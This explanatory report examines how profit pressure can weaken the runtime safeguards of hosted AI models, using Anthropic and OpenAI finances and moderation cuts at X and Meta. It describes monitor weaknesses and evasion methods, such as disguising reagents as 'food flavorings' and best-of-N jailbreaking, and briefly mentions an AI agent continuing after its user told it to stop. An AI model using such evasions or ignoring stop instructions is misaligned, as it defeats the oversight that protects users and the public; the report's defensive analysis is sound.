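# How pressure on profits affects the safeguards and monitoring of deployed AI models

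## Which safeguards run while a model is in use, and what does each one cost?

Companies such as Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI host large AI models and sell access to them through apps or through an API, which lets a customer's own software send requests. Some users ask for help with fraud, hacking or weapons. The companies train their models to refuse such requests, and they also use runtime safeguards, which operate while the model is in use. They filter what goes into and comes out of the model, store records of use, search those records for patterns of abuse, and have staff examine the worst cases.

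A user may not notice whether a model declined a request on its own or a classifier (a separate model that scores text for harmful content) blocked the exchange. Anthropic returns the same "refusal" signal to developers in both cases, and only an extra field in the response tells them apart. The two cost the company very different amounts. It pays for training before launch, and the resulting refusals add almost nothing to the cost of each answer, but it pays for runtime safeguards such as classifiers every day the service is open. Runtime safeguards are therefore among the things a company can cut when it needs to make more money from running its models.

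### The path of a request

When someone types a question about a toxin into a chatbot, the text reaches the company's servers as tokens, the small pieces that a model processes and companies usually bill by. Running the trained model to produce an answer is called inference.

A classifier checks the prompt. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5* explains that the company's checks cover every request and everything else the model reads, including files, web search results and its memory of earlier chats. A passage in a downloaded document can therefore set off a check even when the user's own message is harmless. Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025) describes a simpler tool for images, which compares an uploaded image's hash, a kind of digital fingerprint, against databases of known child sexual abuse material. Only the check on the prompt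 can stop a request before the company has spent anything on an answer.

A classifier that reads only the model's answer is easy to get around if the prompt hides its purpose. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* gives the example of attackers who told a model to refer to chemical reagents as "food flavorings". The answer looks harmless unless it is read with the prompt that set up the code. Anthropic therefore moved to a classifier that reads the prompt and answer together while the model is still writing, which catches more attacks but costs more to run.

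Engineers measure a safeguard's compute overhead as the extra computing it needs, expressed as a percentage of what the model would use without it. They usually limit this overhead with a cascade, in which a check that needs little computing screens every exchange and passes only suspicious ones to a check that needs more. In the system that *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) describes, the first check is a probe, a very small classifier that reads the main model's internal activations and so reuses computing the model has already done. When the probe's score passes a threshold, the system sends the exchange to a larger, separate classifier.

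In a hypothetical example, a thorough check uses half as much computing as the model itself, so running it on every exchange adds 50% overhead. If a probe that adds 1% screens every exchange first and sends only 2% of them to the thorough check, the total overhead falls to 2%. If the probe sends 10%, the total is 6%. Measured overhead has also fallen, from 23.7% for Anthropic's first system to roughly 1% for its successor.

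A cascade also lets the company set the cheap stage to flag content more readily without annoying users. A false positive, meaning a harmless request or account that a safeguard flags or blocks, leads only to a second look at that stage. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) describes a similar arrangement, in which small, fast classifiers pick out content on a sensitive subject and a slower reasoning model then judges it against a written policy. OpenAI sometimes runs the slow model in parallel and lets the answer go out without waiting. The user gets a quick reply, but the company accepts that some harmful text may reach the screen before it intervenes.

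When a live check flags a request or an answer, the company can refuse, cut the answer off partway, give the model an extra instruction to steer its reply, or hand the request to a weaker model. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) calls this last option a fallback. The user still gets an answer, but from a model less able to help make anything dangerous. If the check flagged a harmless request by mistake, a fallback serves the user better than a refusal.

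All of these checks judge one exchange, or at most one conversation, but some misuse can't be recognized from any single exchange. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* gives the example of best-of-N jailbreaking, in which an attacker sends hundreds of slight variations of a prompt in the hope that one will get around the model's safeguards. Each variation looks like a failed attempt, so the company can recognize the attack only by looking at the whole series, which it must have kept.

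Stored logs let a company look back at how its models were used, though storage detects nothing by itself. OpenAI keeps abuse monitoring logs, which may hold prompts, responses and the scores that classifiers gave them. Some business customers have zero data retention (ZDR) agreements, under which the provider does not store their prompts and outputs after processing them. Anthropic's *Covered Models* makes clear that live classifiers still work under these agreements. But the provider loses the ability to look back, which is why Anthropic's 2026 decision to require stored logs for its strongest models met difficulty among regulated businesses.

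A company that keeps logs can use them for abuse monitoring, the analysis of use over time and across accounts. Microsoft scores customers on how often harmful content appears in their traffic, how severe it is, and whether the behavior looks deliberate, and it counts repeated jailbreak attempts as a sign of intent. *Monitoring computer use via hierarchical summarization*, by Sumers, Agarwal and colleagues, describes a more elaborate method for a version of Claude that can operate a computer. A single request to click a button doesn't show whether it came from somebody testing a website or from a click farm, which defrauds advertisers with fake clicks. So one model condenses each exchange to a few hundred tokens, and then a model reads hundreds of those summaries together, usually all from one user, and reports on the overall pattern, citing particular exchanges that a person can check.

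Sumers and colleagues report that the method also flagged attempts to buy ingredients for explosives, which their written specification of harms did not explicitly cover. A classifier trained on a fixed set of harms has trouble detecting harms outside that set.

Another advantage of later analysis is that no user is waiting for it. Classifiers that run afterwards can outperform live ones because they don't face the same limits on time and computing, according to Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025). OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) adds a risk that involves no malicious user, in which an AI agent working on a long task carries on after its user has told it to stop.

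A person then reviews the flagged exchange. OpenAI says in *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) that its reviewers also look at the surrounding conversation and the account's past behavior, because automated systems can pick up a signal "without fully capturing intent or nuance". For example, a crime novelist and someone planning a crime may type the same sentence. The reviewer can confirm the flag, dismiss it, or escalate the case for deeper investigation.

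People review only a small fraction of the traffic. Sumers and colleagues note that having staff read exchanges no classifier has flagged would be impractical at this scale and would raise privacy concerns. Microsoft uses AI models for the first round of review and has employees review some of the cases where the models' confidence is too low. *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation* (2026), a study of hateful tweets, found the same bottleneck on social media, where moderation is limited by the number of people available to act on flagged content once automatic detection works.

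The last safeguard is action against the user, such as a ban, since someone whose request is blocked can reword it and try again. When OpenAI bans someone, it disables the account, looks for the person's other accounts and hears appeals. It notifies the police when conversations point to an imminent and credible risk to others. Microsoft usually lets a business customer explain or fix the problem before it acts, since one of the customer's own users may be responsible. The law requires providers to report apparent child sexual abuse material, so OpenAI keeps images that its systems flag as such, even for customers with zero data retention.

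### Computing, staff and lost sales

Computing is the most visible cost. It reduces the gross margin, the share of revenue left after the direct cost of serving customers, and the same overhead takes a larger share of gross profit when that margin is thin. If a company takes in $100 and spends $60 on inference, its gross margin is 40%. A safeguard with 5% compute overhead adds $3 in costs and lowers the margin to 37%. If inference costs $90 instead, the same safeguard adds $4.50 and cuts gross profit from $10 to $5.50, a drop of 45%.

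Staff costs mostly show up further down, in the operating margin, which is the share of revenue left after all running costs, including staff and training new models (companies differ in where they book these costs). Trust and safety, meaning the people and systems that detect and act on abuse, covers two kinds of work. Engineers build the classifiers and retrain them when attackers find a way through. A classifier for ten million users needs about as many engineers as one for one million, but reviewers work through flags one at a time.

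Another invented example shows how even a low error rate can create a lot of review work. A service handles 10 million exchanges a day, of which 1,000 are truly harmful. Its classifier catches 900 of them and wrongly flags one in every thousand harmless exchanges. That produces about 10,000 false positives a day, so reviewers have about 10,900 flags to check, of which roughly one in twelve is real. At five minutes each, the reviews take over 900 hours a day, or about 114 people working eight-hour shifts. If traffic doubles and nothing else changes, the service needs twice as many reviewers.

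The remaining cost is lost sales. A user whose harmless question is refused may switch to a competitor, and so may one who tires of waiting for a slow check. Blocked requests can also go unbilled. Anthropic, for example, does not charge for some categories of request that it stops before any output. Storing logs can drive away other customers, such as banks and hospitals, because rules about who can see their data may make a provider's logs unacceptable, however well the provider guards them. A company can only estimate the sales it loses, and people inside it can reasonably disagree about the amount.

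| Safeguard | Computing | Staff | Lost sales | What grows with traffic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifiers | A check on every exchange, plus a costlier one on suspicious cases | Engineers who build and retrain them | Refused harmless requests; slower answers | Computing and wrongful refusals; engineers hardly at all |
| Logging | Storage, and reading and writing the data | Security staff who control access | Customers who cannot let a provider hold their data | Storage; security staff only slowly |
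| Abuse monitoring | Analysis of stored exchanges, in full or by sample | Analysts and investigators | Wrongly suspended accounts; customers who object to the storage it needs | Computing, unless the sample shrinks; investigators, if cases rise too |
| Human review | Very little | Reviewers' hours on each flag | Mistaken bans; customers who object to strangers reading their work | Hours, in step with the number of flags |

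The computing costs in the first column fall over time as computing gets cheaper. The hours of review in the bottom row go down only if the company automates the review or sends fewer cases to it.

### How a safeguard weakens while it stays on

Most safeguards have settings that determine how much they protect, so a company can usually save money by adjusting them instead of switching a safeguard off.

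The clearest case is the threshold, the score at which the classifier flags an exchange. Suppose the company in the example above raises it. False positives fall from 10,000 a day to 2,000, but the classifier also catches 600 harmful exchanges a day instead of 900, so it misses 400 instead of 100. The company needs about 27 reviewers instead of 114, and fewer customers run into trouble over harmless exchanges. It can still truthfully say that the classifier runs on all traffic.

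False positives can fall without such a trade. When Anthropic narrowed its biology classifier, it rewrote the underlying rules and retrained the classifier to separate harmless questions from dangerous ones more finely, which can reduce wrongful blocks without letting more harm through. From outside, a more accurate classifier looks the same as a looser threshold, because users notice fewer refusals but can't count the harmful requests that get through. The classifier's size also matters. Anthropic warned in its 2025 safeguards report that the classifiers it deployed were smaller than the ones outside testers had attacked and aimed at a lower false positive rate, so the deployed system might be less robust than the test results implied.

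A company can reduce monitoring by reviewing a smaller sample of traffic. Microsoft says flagged prompts and answers "might be sampled" for automated review, which could mean a large sample or a tiny one. A company can also run classifiers for only some harms, or monitor some customers less. Microsoft does no human review for customers it has approved for modified abuse monitoring, and it concedes that detection may then be less accurate. Google exempts cloud customers who have signed a master agreement from human review by default.

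Storage periods vary. Google keeps prompts and outputs for 55 days on its Gemini API, according to Google's *Abuse monitoring*, while its cloud service may keep logs for up to 30 or up to 90 days, depending on the model. The effect of a shorter period depends on the type of misuse. Anthropic expects that an amateur trying to build a weapon with a model's help would need dozens of queries spread over weeks or months. A company that deleted its logs after seven days would have only a fragment of such a project on record at any time, but its logs could still hold a full burst of jailbreak attempts made in a single afternoon.

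Some loosening is planned from the start. OpenAI often launches a model with strict policies and a lot of computing for safety checks, then adjusts the policies as it learns the real risks. This approach is sensible, but a later reduction could reflect either better knowledge or a tighter budget, and the company could announce it the same way in both cases.

Review can also get slower. If 1,000 flags arrive each day and the staff can clear 900, then after a month 3,000 cases are waiting and a new one sits for more than three days. That delay does modest harm if the flagged account is sending spam, but if a conversation points to violence the next day, the reviewer opens it too late.

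## How much pressure is there on the profit from running models?

A company's temptation to make such savings depends partly on how much it earns from running its models. Outsiders mostly had to guess how much Anthropic earned this way until October 2026, when it published its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document a US company files before selling shares to the public. An amendment a week later added third-quarter results. OpenAI has not yet published such a filing, so its figures come from leaked accounts and press reports of what it told investors.

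### What the accounts show

Anthropic's revenue was $4.6 billion in 2025. In the first nine months of 2026 it was $33.2 billion, according to Strauss and O'Reilly (2026) in *Anthropic Needs to Disclose Its Tokenomics Before Its IPO*. The company made its first quarterly operating profit in the second quarter of 2026 but returned to a loss in the third.

OpenAI loses far more. Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up* puts OpenAI's 2025 costs at $34 billion and its revenue at $13.07 billion, based on accounts that the journalist Ed Zitron reported and the Financial Times verified. The table's figures for the two latest quarters come from Dina (2026), *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen*.

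| Company | Period | Revenue | Operating profit or loss | Per dollar of revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | First quarter 2026 | $4.7 billion | $1.7 billion loss | 35 cents lost |
| Anthropic | Second quarter 2026 | $11.6 billion | $974 million profit | 8 cents earned |
| Anthropic | Third quarter 2026 | $17.0 billion | $567 million loss | 3 cents lost |
| OpenAI | All of 2025 | $13.1 billion | $20.9 billion loss | $1.60 lost |
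| OpenAI | Second quarter 2026 | $6.7 billion | $10.1 billion loss (adjusted) | $1.50 lost |
| OpenAI | Third quarter 2026 | $10.0 billion | $10.9 billion loss (adjusted) | $1.09 lost |

OpenAI's adjusted figure leaves out some costs, including $2.6 billion of pay in shares in the third quarter, according to 金融界's *OpenAI季度营收暴增近50%至百亿美元，但亏损仍在扩大* (2026), a Chinese account of the Wall Street Journal's reporting. Anthropic's adjusted figure for that quarter, which also leaves out share pay, is a profit of 15 cents per dollar of revenue. The companies also count sales differently. Anthropic includes what customers buy through its cloud partners, while OpenAI counts only its share of some partner sales. This makes Anthropic's revenue look larger by comparison, but the effect is far too small to explain the difference in losses.

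These totals combine the business of answering customers with the much more expensive business of developing new models. Serving customers cost Anthropic $2.4 billion in the first half of 2026, on revenue of $16.28 billion, according to Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*. That works out at a gross margin of about 85%, and Palazzolo, in *Why Anthropic's 85% Margin Is a Reality Check for Skeptics*, gives the same figure. Numbers from the research firm Sacra put all of Anthropic's computing for the half at about $8.9 billion, so serving customers used roughly a quarter of it. (Kahn puts research computing alone at $9.7 billion, which is more than the total, so that number probably includes salaries and other research costs.)

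Anthropic's margin of 85% leaves a lot of room for safeguards. The company spends about $15 of every $100 in sales on serving customers, so a safeguard with 5% compute overhead would add about 75 cents. OpenAI's losses are too large for dropping safeguards to make much difference. Even if serving customers used up all $10 billion of its third-quarter revenue, a safeguard with 1% overhead would cost about $100 million, less than 1% of the quarter's adjusted loss.

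### Computing bought a year ahead

Anthropic typically contracts for computing capacity 12 to 18 months in advance. Strauss and O'Reilly compare the company to an airline that leases aircraft and must start paying when the planes arrive, whether or not it has sold the seats.

Suppose a company expects $10 billion in revenue for a quarter next year. It signs contracts for $5 billion of computing and plans another $4 billion of other costs, which would leave a profit of $1 billion. If sales are 10% below the forecast, the entire profit is gone, because the computing bill is still $5 billion. If demand is above the forecast, the company has to turn customers away or rent extra computers at short notice, at whatever the market price is that month.

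Profits can swing quickly from one quarter to the next. In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic's revenue rose 144% while its compute costs rose 64%, and it made a profit. In the third quarter, revenue rose 47% while compute costs rose 77%, and it made an operating loss of $567 million. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) quotes the company's explanation. Anthropic had bought $5.0 billion of computing under short-term commitments, about half of the quarter's computing bill, and this capacity "currently costs significantly more" than the same capacity under its multi-year contracts.

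Anthropic's headline loss makes the quarter look worse than it was. The loss included a $2.0 billion non-cash charge for matching employees' charitable donations, without which the company would have reported an operating profit of about $1.4 billion. The adjusted margin, which better reflects the effect of expensive computing, fell from 19% to 15%, according to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*.

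About 80% of Anthropic's first-half revenue came from businesses that pay according to use, and many of them can cut back with little or no notice. Anthropic has much less freedom to cut its own spending, because it must pay for much of its computing capacity however little its customers use. Some of its supply contracts are more flexible. SpaceX, which owns the rival developer xAI, charges Anthropic $1.25 billion a month for capacity, but Cape Fear Advisors note that either side can end the deal on 90 days' notice.

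If sales disappoint, a company cannot cut most of its computing bill, which is fixed by long contracts. Cutting research is risky because customers move quickly to newer models. Lorica (2026) reports in *Anthropic's IPO* that models released in the six months before September brought in more than 80% of Anthropic's third-quarter revenue. That leaves costs that a manager can reduce within months, such as marketing and staff, including trust and safety teams. The company can also try to win back sales, for instance by refusing fewer requests. Long computing contracts may therefore put more pressure on reviewers and classifier thresholds than on the computing that safeguards use.

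### What a safeguard displaces when computers are scarce

The cost of a safety classifier also depends on its opportunity cost, which is the value of the best other use of the same computers. A company with idle machines gives up little by running the classifier on them, but if every machine is busy and customers are waiting, the classifier takes up computing that the company could have sold.

In the first half of 2026, Anthropic earned $16.28 billion in revenue and spent $2.4 billion on computing to serve customers, or about $6.80 in revenue per dollar. At that rate, a safeguard that uses $1 million of computing could displace up to $6.8 million of sales in a real computing shortage. Revenue per dollar was lower across all of the company's computing, which includes training new models. It was $2.08 in the second quarter, and at that rate the same safeguard displaces $2.08 million of sales.

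A safeguard with 1% overhead, run on all of Anthropic's traffic in the first half of 2026, would have used about $24 million of computing. If the company could have sold that capacity to other customers at its usual prices, the lost sales would come to about $163 million. With an overhead of 23.7%, the figure for Anthropic's first classifier system, the computing would have cost roughly half a billion dollars and the lost sales would approach $3.9 billion. A company short of computing capacity therefore has equally strong reasons to make its safeguards more efficient and to run fewer of them.

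Those are upper limits, because the extra customers might have paid less than average or there might not have been enough of them. More importantly, lost sales are the right measure of a safeguard's cost only when a company can't rent more machines. If it can, the safeguard costs only the price of replacing the computing it uses. Anthropic was renting in the third quarter, so a check that used $1 million of computing at its long-term prices cost it $1 million plus the premium for short-term capacity. Anthropic hasn't disclosed how large that premium is.

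The pressure probably shifts with demand. During a shortage of machines, the company has enough revenue to pay its reviewers, but every classifier uses machines that could serve paying customers. In a slump, classifiers cost little to run, though not nothing, since the developer can usually use idle machines for research. The company then looks for savings in its staff and worries more about annoying its remaining customers.

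Acting on what the safeguards find can also cost revenue. Lorica reports that 5% to 7% of Anthropic's recent revenue came from customers later found to be violating its usage policies or commercial terms. Some of those violations may not have involved dangerous use, but the share is not far below the 8% operating margin of Anthropic's one profitable quarter. Removing all of those customers at once would hurt profits, unless the company was short of computing capacity and could sell the freed capacity to other customers.

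### Price cuts, open models and free users

The 85% margin may not last. The research group Epoch AI estimated in September 2026 that the cost of reaching a given score on a benchmark, a standard test of AI models, has been falling about 13-fold a year. Developers don't lose revenue nearly that fast, because customers keep moving to newer, more expensive models. But Anthropic gave up about $600 million between the second and third quarters through lower prices on new models and contract discounts, according to Nolan. That is about 5% of its second-quarter revenue.

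OpenAI's revenue recovered in the third quarter partly because of what Dina, citing Bloomberg, calls aggressive price cuts. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, expects more price cuts now that Anthropic's margins are public and OpenAI can use them to set its own prices.

PitchBook's *Anthropic Is Winning on Value Not Price* (2026) points out that a price cut reduces gross margin unless better hardware or fuller use of the machines makes up for it, and that price lists don't show which has happened. Suppose Anthropic halved its prices with no change in sales volume or costs. For every $100 it used to earn, it would earn $50, still spend $15 on serving, and keep $35. A safeguard that adds 5% to serving costs would then take about 2% of gross profit, up from just under 1%. Prices would have to fall by 80% before the safeguard took 15% of gross profit, and by then costs would almost certainly have fallen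 too.

Companies that host open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, probably have much thinner profit margins. Several hosts can offer the same model, so customers have little reason to pay one more than another. These hosts don't have to pay to train new models, but if competition pushes their prices close to the cost of running the model, every safeguard takes a large share of the remaining profit. Lorica predicts that improving open-weight models will pull down the big developers' prices too, since customers will have a credible alternative for at least some of their work.

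Free users pay nothing, but their conversations need the same checks as anyone else's. In February 2026 OpenAI began showing advertisements in ChatGPT, which its chief executive, Sam Altman, had once called a last resort. By August the advertising business was on course to bring in $1 billion a year, according to *OpenAI Is Sustaining Enormous Losses* (Landymore, 2026). OpenAI's total revenue was running at about $50 billion a year by the end of September, so advertising supplied around 2% of it. Unless free users cost very little to serve, they still lose the company money, and any safeguard that runs on their conversations adds to the loss.

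### Cash in the bank

There is a good case that none of this amounts to serious pressure, at least at Anthropic. The company's revenue per dollar of computing rose from about 40 cents in early 2025 to $2.08 in the second quarter of 2026, and was still $1.72 after the expensive third quarter. According to Sacra, its operations brought in $6.6 billion more cash than they used in the first nine months of 2026. Mowshowitz (2026) observes in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that Anthropic still held $131 billion of the $141 billion it had raised from investors. It then raised a record $81.3 billion by selling shares to the public in November, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026).

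Anthropic has commitments of about $895.4 billion, nearly all for computing and infrastructure. *Anthropic更新招股书* (吕, 2026), a Chinese report on the company's amended filing, puts the amount due in the 12 months from October 2026 at about $69.8 billion. Anthropic had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit at the end of September, enough to cover that year's commitments twice without selling shares to the public. Later commitments will be harder to cover, with about $447.5 billion due by the end of 2030. The company told investors, "We must grow our customer base and expand revenue rapidly" to meet its commitments.

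A company in this position can easily pay for its classifiers and reviewers. Slower growth is a bigger problem, so safeguards that put customers off seem more at risk than those that only use computing power. Mowshowitz lists data retention among the problems behind Anthropic's weaker third quarter. Public shareholders can't simply order the company to drop its data retention rule, because the founders and a trust keep control, but managers still have to bring in the revenue.

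Of the two companies, OpenAI is more likely to come under pressure to save money quickly. 吕, citing market sources, reports that OpenAI has lowered the target for its latest fundraising round from $30 billion to $20 billion. That is less than two quarters of adjusted losses at the latest rate, although accounting losses can differ a good deal from the cash a company spends.

### What the companies don't disclose

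Anthropic does not report how many tokens its models process for customers, what it earns and spends per token, or how much of its contracted computing capacity has arrived and is in use. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether it is short of machines in a given month. Strauss and O'Reilly want US regulators to require such figures, and point out that oil and gas producers already have to report their output, average price and average production cost.

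Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI appears to have published what it spends on runtime safeguards. That figure would mean little without the volume of traffic. If a company raised its safeguards budget from $100 million to $150 million in a year when its traffic tripled, it could announce a 50% increase while spending half as much per token. The drop in spending per token might come from a more efficient classifier that catches just as much, or from reviewing a smaller sample of conversations. With neither the budget nor the token count in the accounts, an investor couldn't detect this drop.

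## What happened when social platforms cut their moderation staff?

Social media companies faced a similar problem before AI companies did. Since 2022, several have cut the staff who find and act on abuse, and researchers have measured some of what followed. The best-documented case is X, which Elon Musk bought as Twitter in October 2022.

### Who left X

The staffing figures are public because a regulator demanded them. In June 2023 eSafety, Australia's online safety regulator, sent X a legal notice asking how many people had worked on safety before and after the purchase. It found that X's response did not comply with the notice, and the company supplied some of the missing information after the deadline. eSafety's *Basic Online Safety Expectations* (2024) gives these worldwide totals:

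| Staff | October 27, 2022 | May 31, 2023 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety engineers | 279 | 55 | −80% |
| Public policy staff | 68 | 15 | −78% |
| Moderators employed by X | 107 | 51 | −52% |
| Moderators working as contractors | 2,613 | 2,305 | −12% |
| All trust and safety staff | 4,062 | 2,849 | −30% |

X had about 24 contract moderators for every one it employed, and most of the contractors stayed, so the total number of moderators fell by only 13%. The engineers who worked on safety and the staff who dealt with governments and outside groups nearly disappeared. (The rows overlap in ways that are hard to untangle. In the Asia-Pacific region X reported 111 trust and safety staff but more than 2,000 moderators, so subtracting one row from another doesn't show who else left.)

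Musk fired half of Twitter's employees on November 4, 2022, including 15% of the moderation team, according to *Auditing the Compliance and Enforcement of Twitter's Advertising Policy* (2023). Within a month of the purchase, most of the workforce had been laid off or had resigned. Cuts to the company's own payroll would have affected contractors less, so the pattern in the table may reflect who was on that payroll more than any judgment about which safety work mattered.

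When moderators leave, the queue of reports grows the same week, but after engineers leave, the detection software keeps running, so it may take months for anyone to notice that nobody is updating it as users find ways around it. X also had no automated tools for detecting hate in direct messages or mass attacks on a single person, and with 55 safety engineers it was poorly equipped to build them.

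X became slower to respond when users reported hateful conduct. The median response time rose from 10 hours to 12 for posts and from 16 hours to 28 for direct messages. The delay for direct messages matters more, since X relied entirely on reports to find hate there. Some of the delay would probably have happened even without the cuts, because the remaining staff had more reports to handle. X received about 865,000 reports of hateful conduct in the nine months before the purchase and about 830,000 in the seven months after it, so the number per day rose by nearly a quarter.

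The moderators' decisions changed less than the speed at which they made them. X agreed that a post broke its rules in 0.86% of reports before the purchase and 0.75% afterwards, a difference that eSafety did not consider significant.

### Did hate speech and spam increase?

Early studies found a sharp rise in hate speech. *Auditing Elon Musk's Impact on Hate Speech and Bots* (2023) followed users who had posted hateful tweets and compared the month before the purchase with the month after. Their daily rate of hate speech nearly doubled. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue, a research organization, found that the weekly average of antisemitic tweets in English rose from 6,204 to 12,762.

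Those studies covered a few weeks or months, so the rise might have been temporary. Hickey, Fessler and colleagues (2025), in *X under Musk's leadership*, examined posts from January 2022 to June 2023. They took five random five-minute windows a day, collected English posts containing a term from a list of slurs, and used an automated toxicity score to remove the milder ones. When they read 100 of the remaining posts, 91 were clearly harmful.

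Hickey and colleagues estimate that the weekly number of hateful posts on X rose from 2,179 to 3,246, or about 50%, while ordinary posts rose by 8%. The increase lasted until at least May 2023. Total likes on hateful posts rose by 70%, mostly because there were more such posts. The average hateful post received 2.7 likes, up from 2.4. X's stated policy was to leave more of this material up but show it to fewer people, and it told eSafety that posts it had labeled as hateful got 81% less reach. Hickey and colleagues found no sign that the average hateful post became less visible, assuming likes are a fair guide to views.

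It is much harder to show that the staff cuts caused the increase. Hate speech began to rise just before Musk took over, when the old moderation team was still in place, perhaps because users expected looser rules. X also reinstated 6,103 banned accounts, which eSafety understands to be the Australian ones. Media reports put the worldwide number at 62,000. The regulator's head, Julie Inman Grant, called the combination of fewer staff and returning offenders "a bit of a perfect storm". eSafety's *Report reveals the extent of deep cuts to safety staff* says X gave the reinstated accounts no extra scrutiny.

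The increase also varied by target. Posts with transphobic slurs rose by 260%, those with racist slurs by 42% and those with homophobic slurs by about 30%. Cutting moderators would presumably have let through more posts of all three kinds, but the much larger rise in transphobic posts fits better with other events of April 2023, when X deleted protections for transgender people from its policy and a beer advertisement with a transgender woman set off a boycott. Hickey and colleagues make no causal claim, and their data cannot separate the effect of the layoffs from the effects of other events.

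The results on fake accounts are the best evidence that the cuts did limited damage. The study looked for accounts that behaved suspiciously alike, for example by posting the same hashtags in the same order or reposting the same material. These accounts did not post significantly more after the purchase, as they should have if losing four-fifths of the safety engineers had quickly crippled X's defenses against spam. However, randomly chosen accounts looked more like bots than before, and posts promoting cryptocurrencies, which are often spam, became much more common.

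X's moderation was already uneven before the staff cuts. *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation* examined tweets from September 2022, the month before Musk took over, and checked five months later which ones Twitter had acted against. Twitter removed scams and adult content more readily than hate speech, and most of that enforcement probably happened before the takeover. The advertising audit found adult ads running on X despite a worldwide ban, especially in languages other than English, and cited earlier research that found similar failures with ordinary tweets.

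### Cuts at Meta, Google and TikTok

Other companies cut staff in the same period but published less about it. Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, announced about 21,000 job cuts in late 2022 and early 2023, and Google's parent company announced 12,000 in January 2023. Those totals cover every kind of work, so they can't be used to measure how much safety capacity was lost.

In September 2022 Meta disbanded its Responsible Innovation team, around two dozen engineers and ethics specialists who looked for possible harms in the company's products. Fortune (2022) reported that Meta planned to move most of them to other jobs but did not guarantee everyone a place. The loss was small but clear, because even if they all stayed at Meta, no team would have looking for such harms as its main task.

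In 2025 Meta began to automate similar work across the company, where staff had been reviewing new features for risks to privacy and society before launch. Connecticut Public's *Meta plans to replace humans with AI* (2025) quotes an internal post in which Michel Protti, the executive in charge, said that automation and giving product teams more say would "simplify decision-making" in 90% of cases. Some employees thought he was playing down the risks. Product teams usually want to launch, so giving them more say weakens the review even if the software is good.

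In July 2026, TikTok also announced plans to cut 300 jobs in Dublin, largely in trust and safety, after several rounds of cuts to its moderation team in Singapore. According to RMIT's *The Repost* (2026), the company said it was adopting new technology, and it may also outsource more of the work. There seems to be no study of the results comparable to those on X.

### What happened when Meta loosened its enforcement

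In January 2025 Meta scaled back its automated enforcement, with no large layoff of moderators at the same time. Its automated systems had searched for all kinds of violations. After the change they searched mainly for the most serious ones, such as terrorism and drugs, and Meta generally waited for a user's report before acting on the rest. Platformer's *Meta surrenders to the right on speech* lists this alongside other changes, including an end to some restrictions on what users could say about immigrants and transgender people, and treats them all as a political concession.

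Meta also raised the thresholds of its classifiers and switched off some systems that made too many mistakes. Meta's *Integrity Reports, First Quarter 2025* (2025) reports that the company was removing millions of items a day in December 2024, and that one or two in ten of those removals may have been wrong. By the end of March 2025, Meta had halved its mistakes in the United States. By the summer, the reduction had passed 75%, according to *Integrity Reports, Second Quarter 2025* (2025).

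Any company that raises a threshold makes this trade-off, but Meta is unusual in publishing figures for both sides of it. The company estimates prevalence, which is the share of all views that go to posts that break its rules. Prevalence hardly changed in most categories, but violent and graphic content on Facebook rose from about one view in 1,500 to about one in 500 in a year and a half. The later figures in this table come from Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025), *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) and *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026).

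| Quarter | Violent and graphic content, share of views on Facebook | Meta's explanation for the change |
|---|---|---|
| Fourth, 2024 | 0.06–0.07% | |
| First, 2025 | About 0.09% | More sharing of such content, and work to reduce mistakes |
| Second, 2025 | Higher, but no figure in the summary | Changes made to reduce mistakes |
| Third, 2025 | 0.19–0.20% | Largely new training and procedures for reviewers, which affected how they labeled samples |
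| Fourth, 2025 | 0.15–0.16% | Adjustments to detection technology |
| Second, 2026 | 0.20–0.21% | Real-world events |

Meta itself blamed its looser enforcement for part of the rise in the first half of 2025, which is stronger evidence of cause than any available for X. The size of the effect is uncertain because the biggest jump came in the quarter when Meta changed how its reviewers labeled the samples. Meta has since started using AI in these measurements, so comparisons across the whole period are not very reliable.

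Much of the fall in mistakes seems to have come from removing fewer posts. Meta says about 10% of its removals worldwide were wrong in the third quarter of 2025, compared with its estimate of 10% to 20% in December 2024. The two estimates don't cover exactly the same content, but they suggest that the average removal became somewhat more reliable, though nowhere near four times as reliable.

### Meta hands its reviews to AI

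In March 2026 Meta announced that it would rely less on outside moderation firms and more on AI. Those firms include Accenture, according to Bloomberg's *Meta to Reduce Role of Outside Content Moderators in Favor of AI* (2026). Meta uses thousands of contractors, and Engadget's *Meta will move away from human content moderators* notes that the company did not say how many would lose their work. By June large language models were handling about half of the requests that used to go to human reviewers. Meta wanted to raise that share to at least 90% for some kinds of violation by the end of the year, according to a Financial Times report cited in Wallace (2026), *Meta says automation wrongly took down No Kings. It’s automating more anyway*.

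Meta's own figures support the change. Meta (2026) reports that in early tests the new systems caught twice as much adult sexual solicitation as its review teams and made over 60% fewer mistakes. Their advantage was smaller in later tests covering more kinds of content, where they caught 10% more violations than human reviewers and made 13% fewer mistakes. The share of Facebook views that went to nudity and sexual activity fell by almost a third between the end of 2025 and the second quarter of 2026, which Meta credits to language models.

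Employees give a bleaker account. *Meta insiders warn AI moderation push risks sweeping political consequences* (2026), which summarizes an investigation by the Guardian, describes "skeleton teams" after layoffs that cut some groups by half or two-thirds. Citing the same investigation, Harrison Dupré (2026) reports instead in *Meta’s Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken* that those teams still have half or two-thirds of their staff. Employees told the Guardian that the AI misses nuance, especially outside English, and that users have more trouble getting a wrong decision reversed. One employee tried to contact certain teams about a problem and found that they no longer existed.

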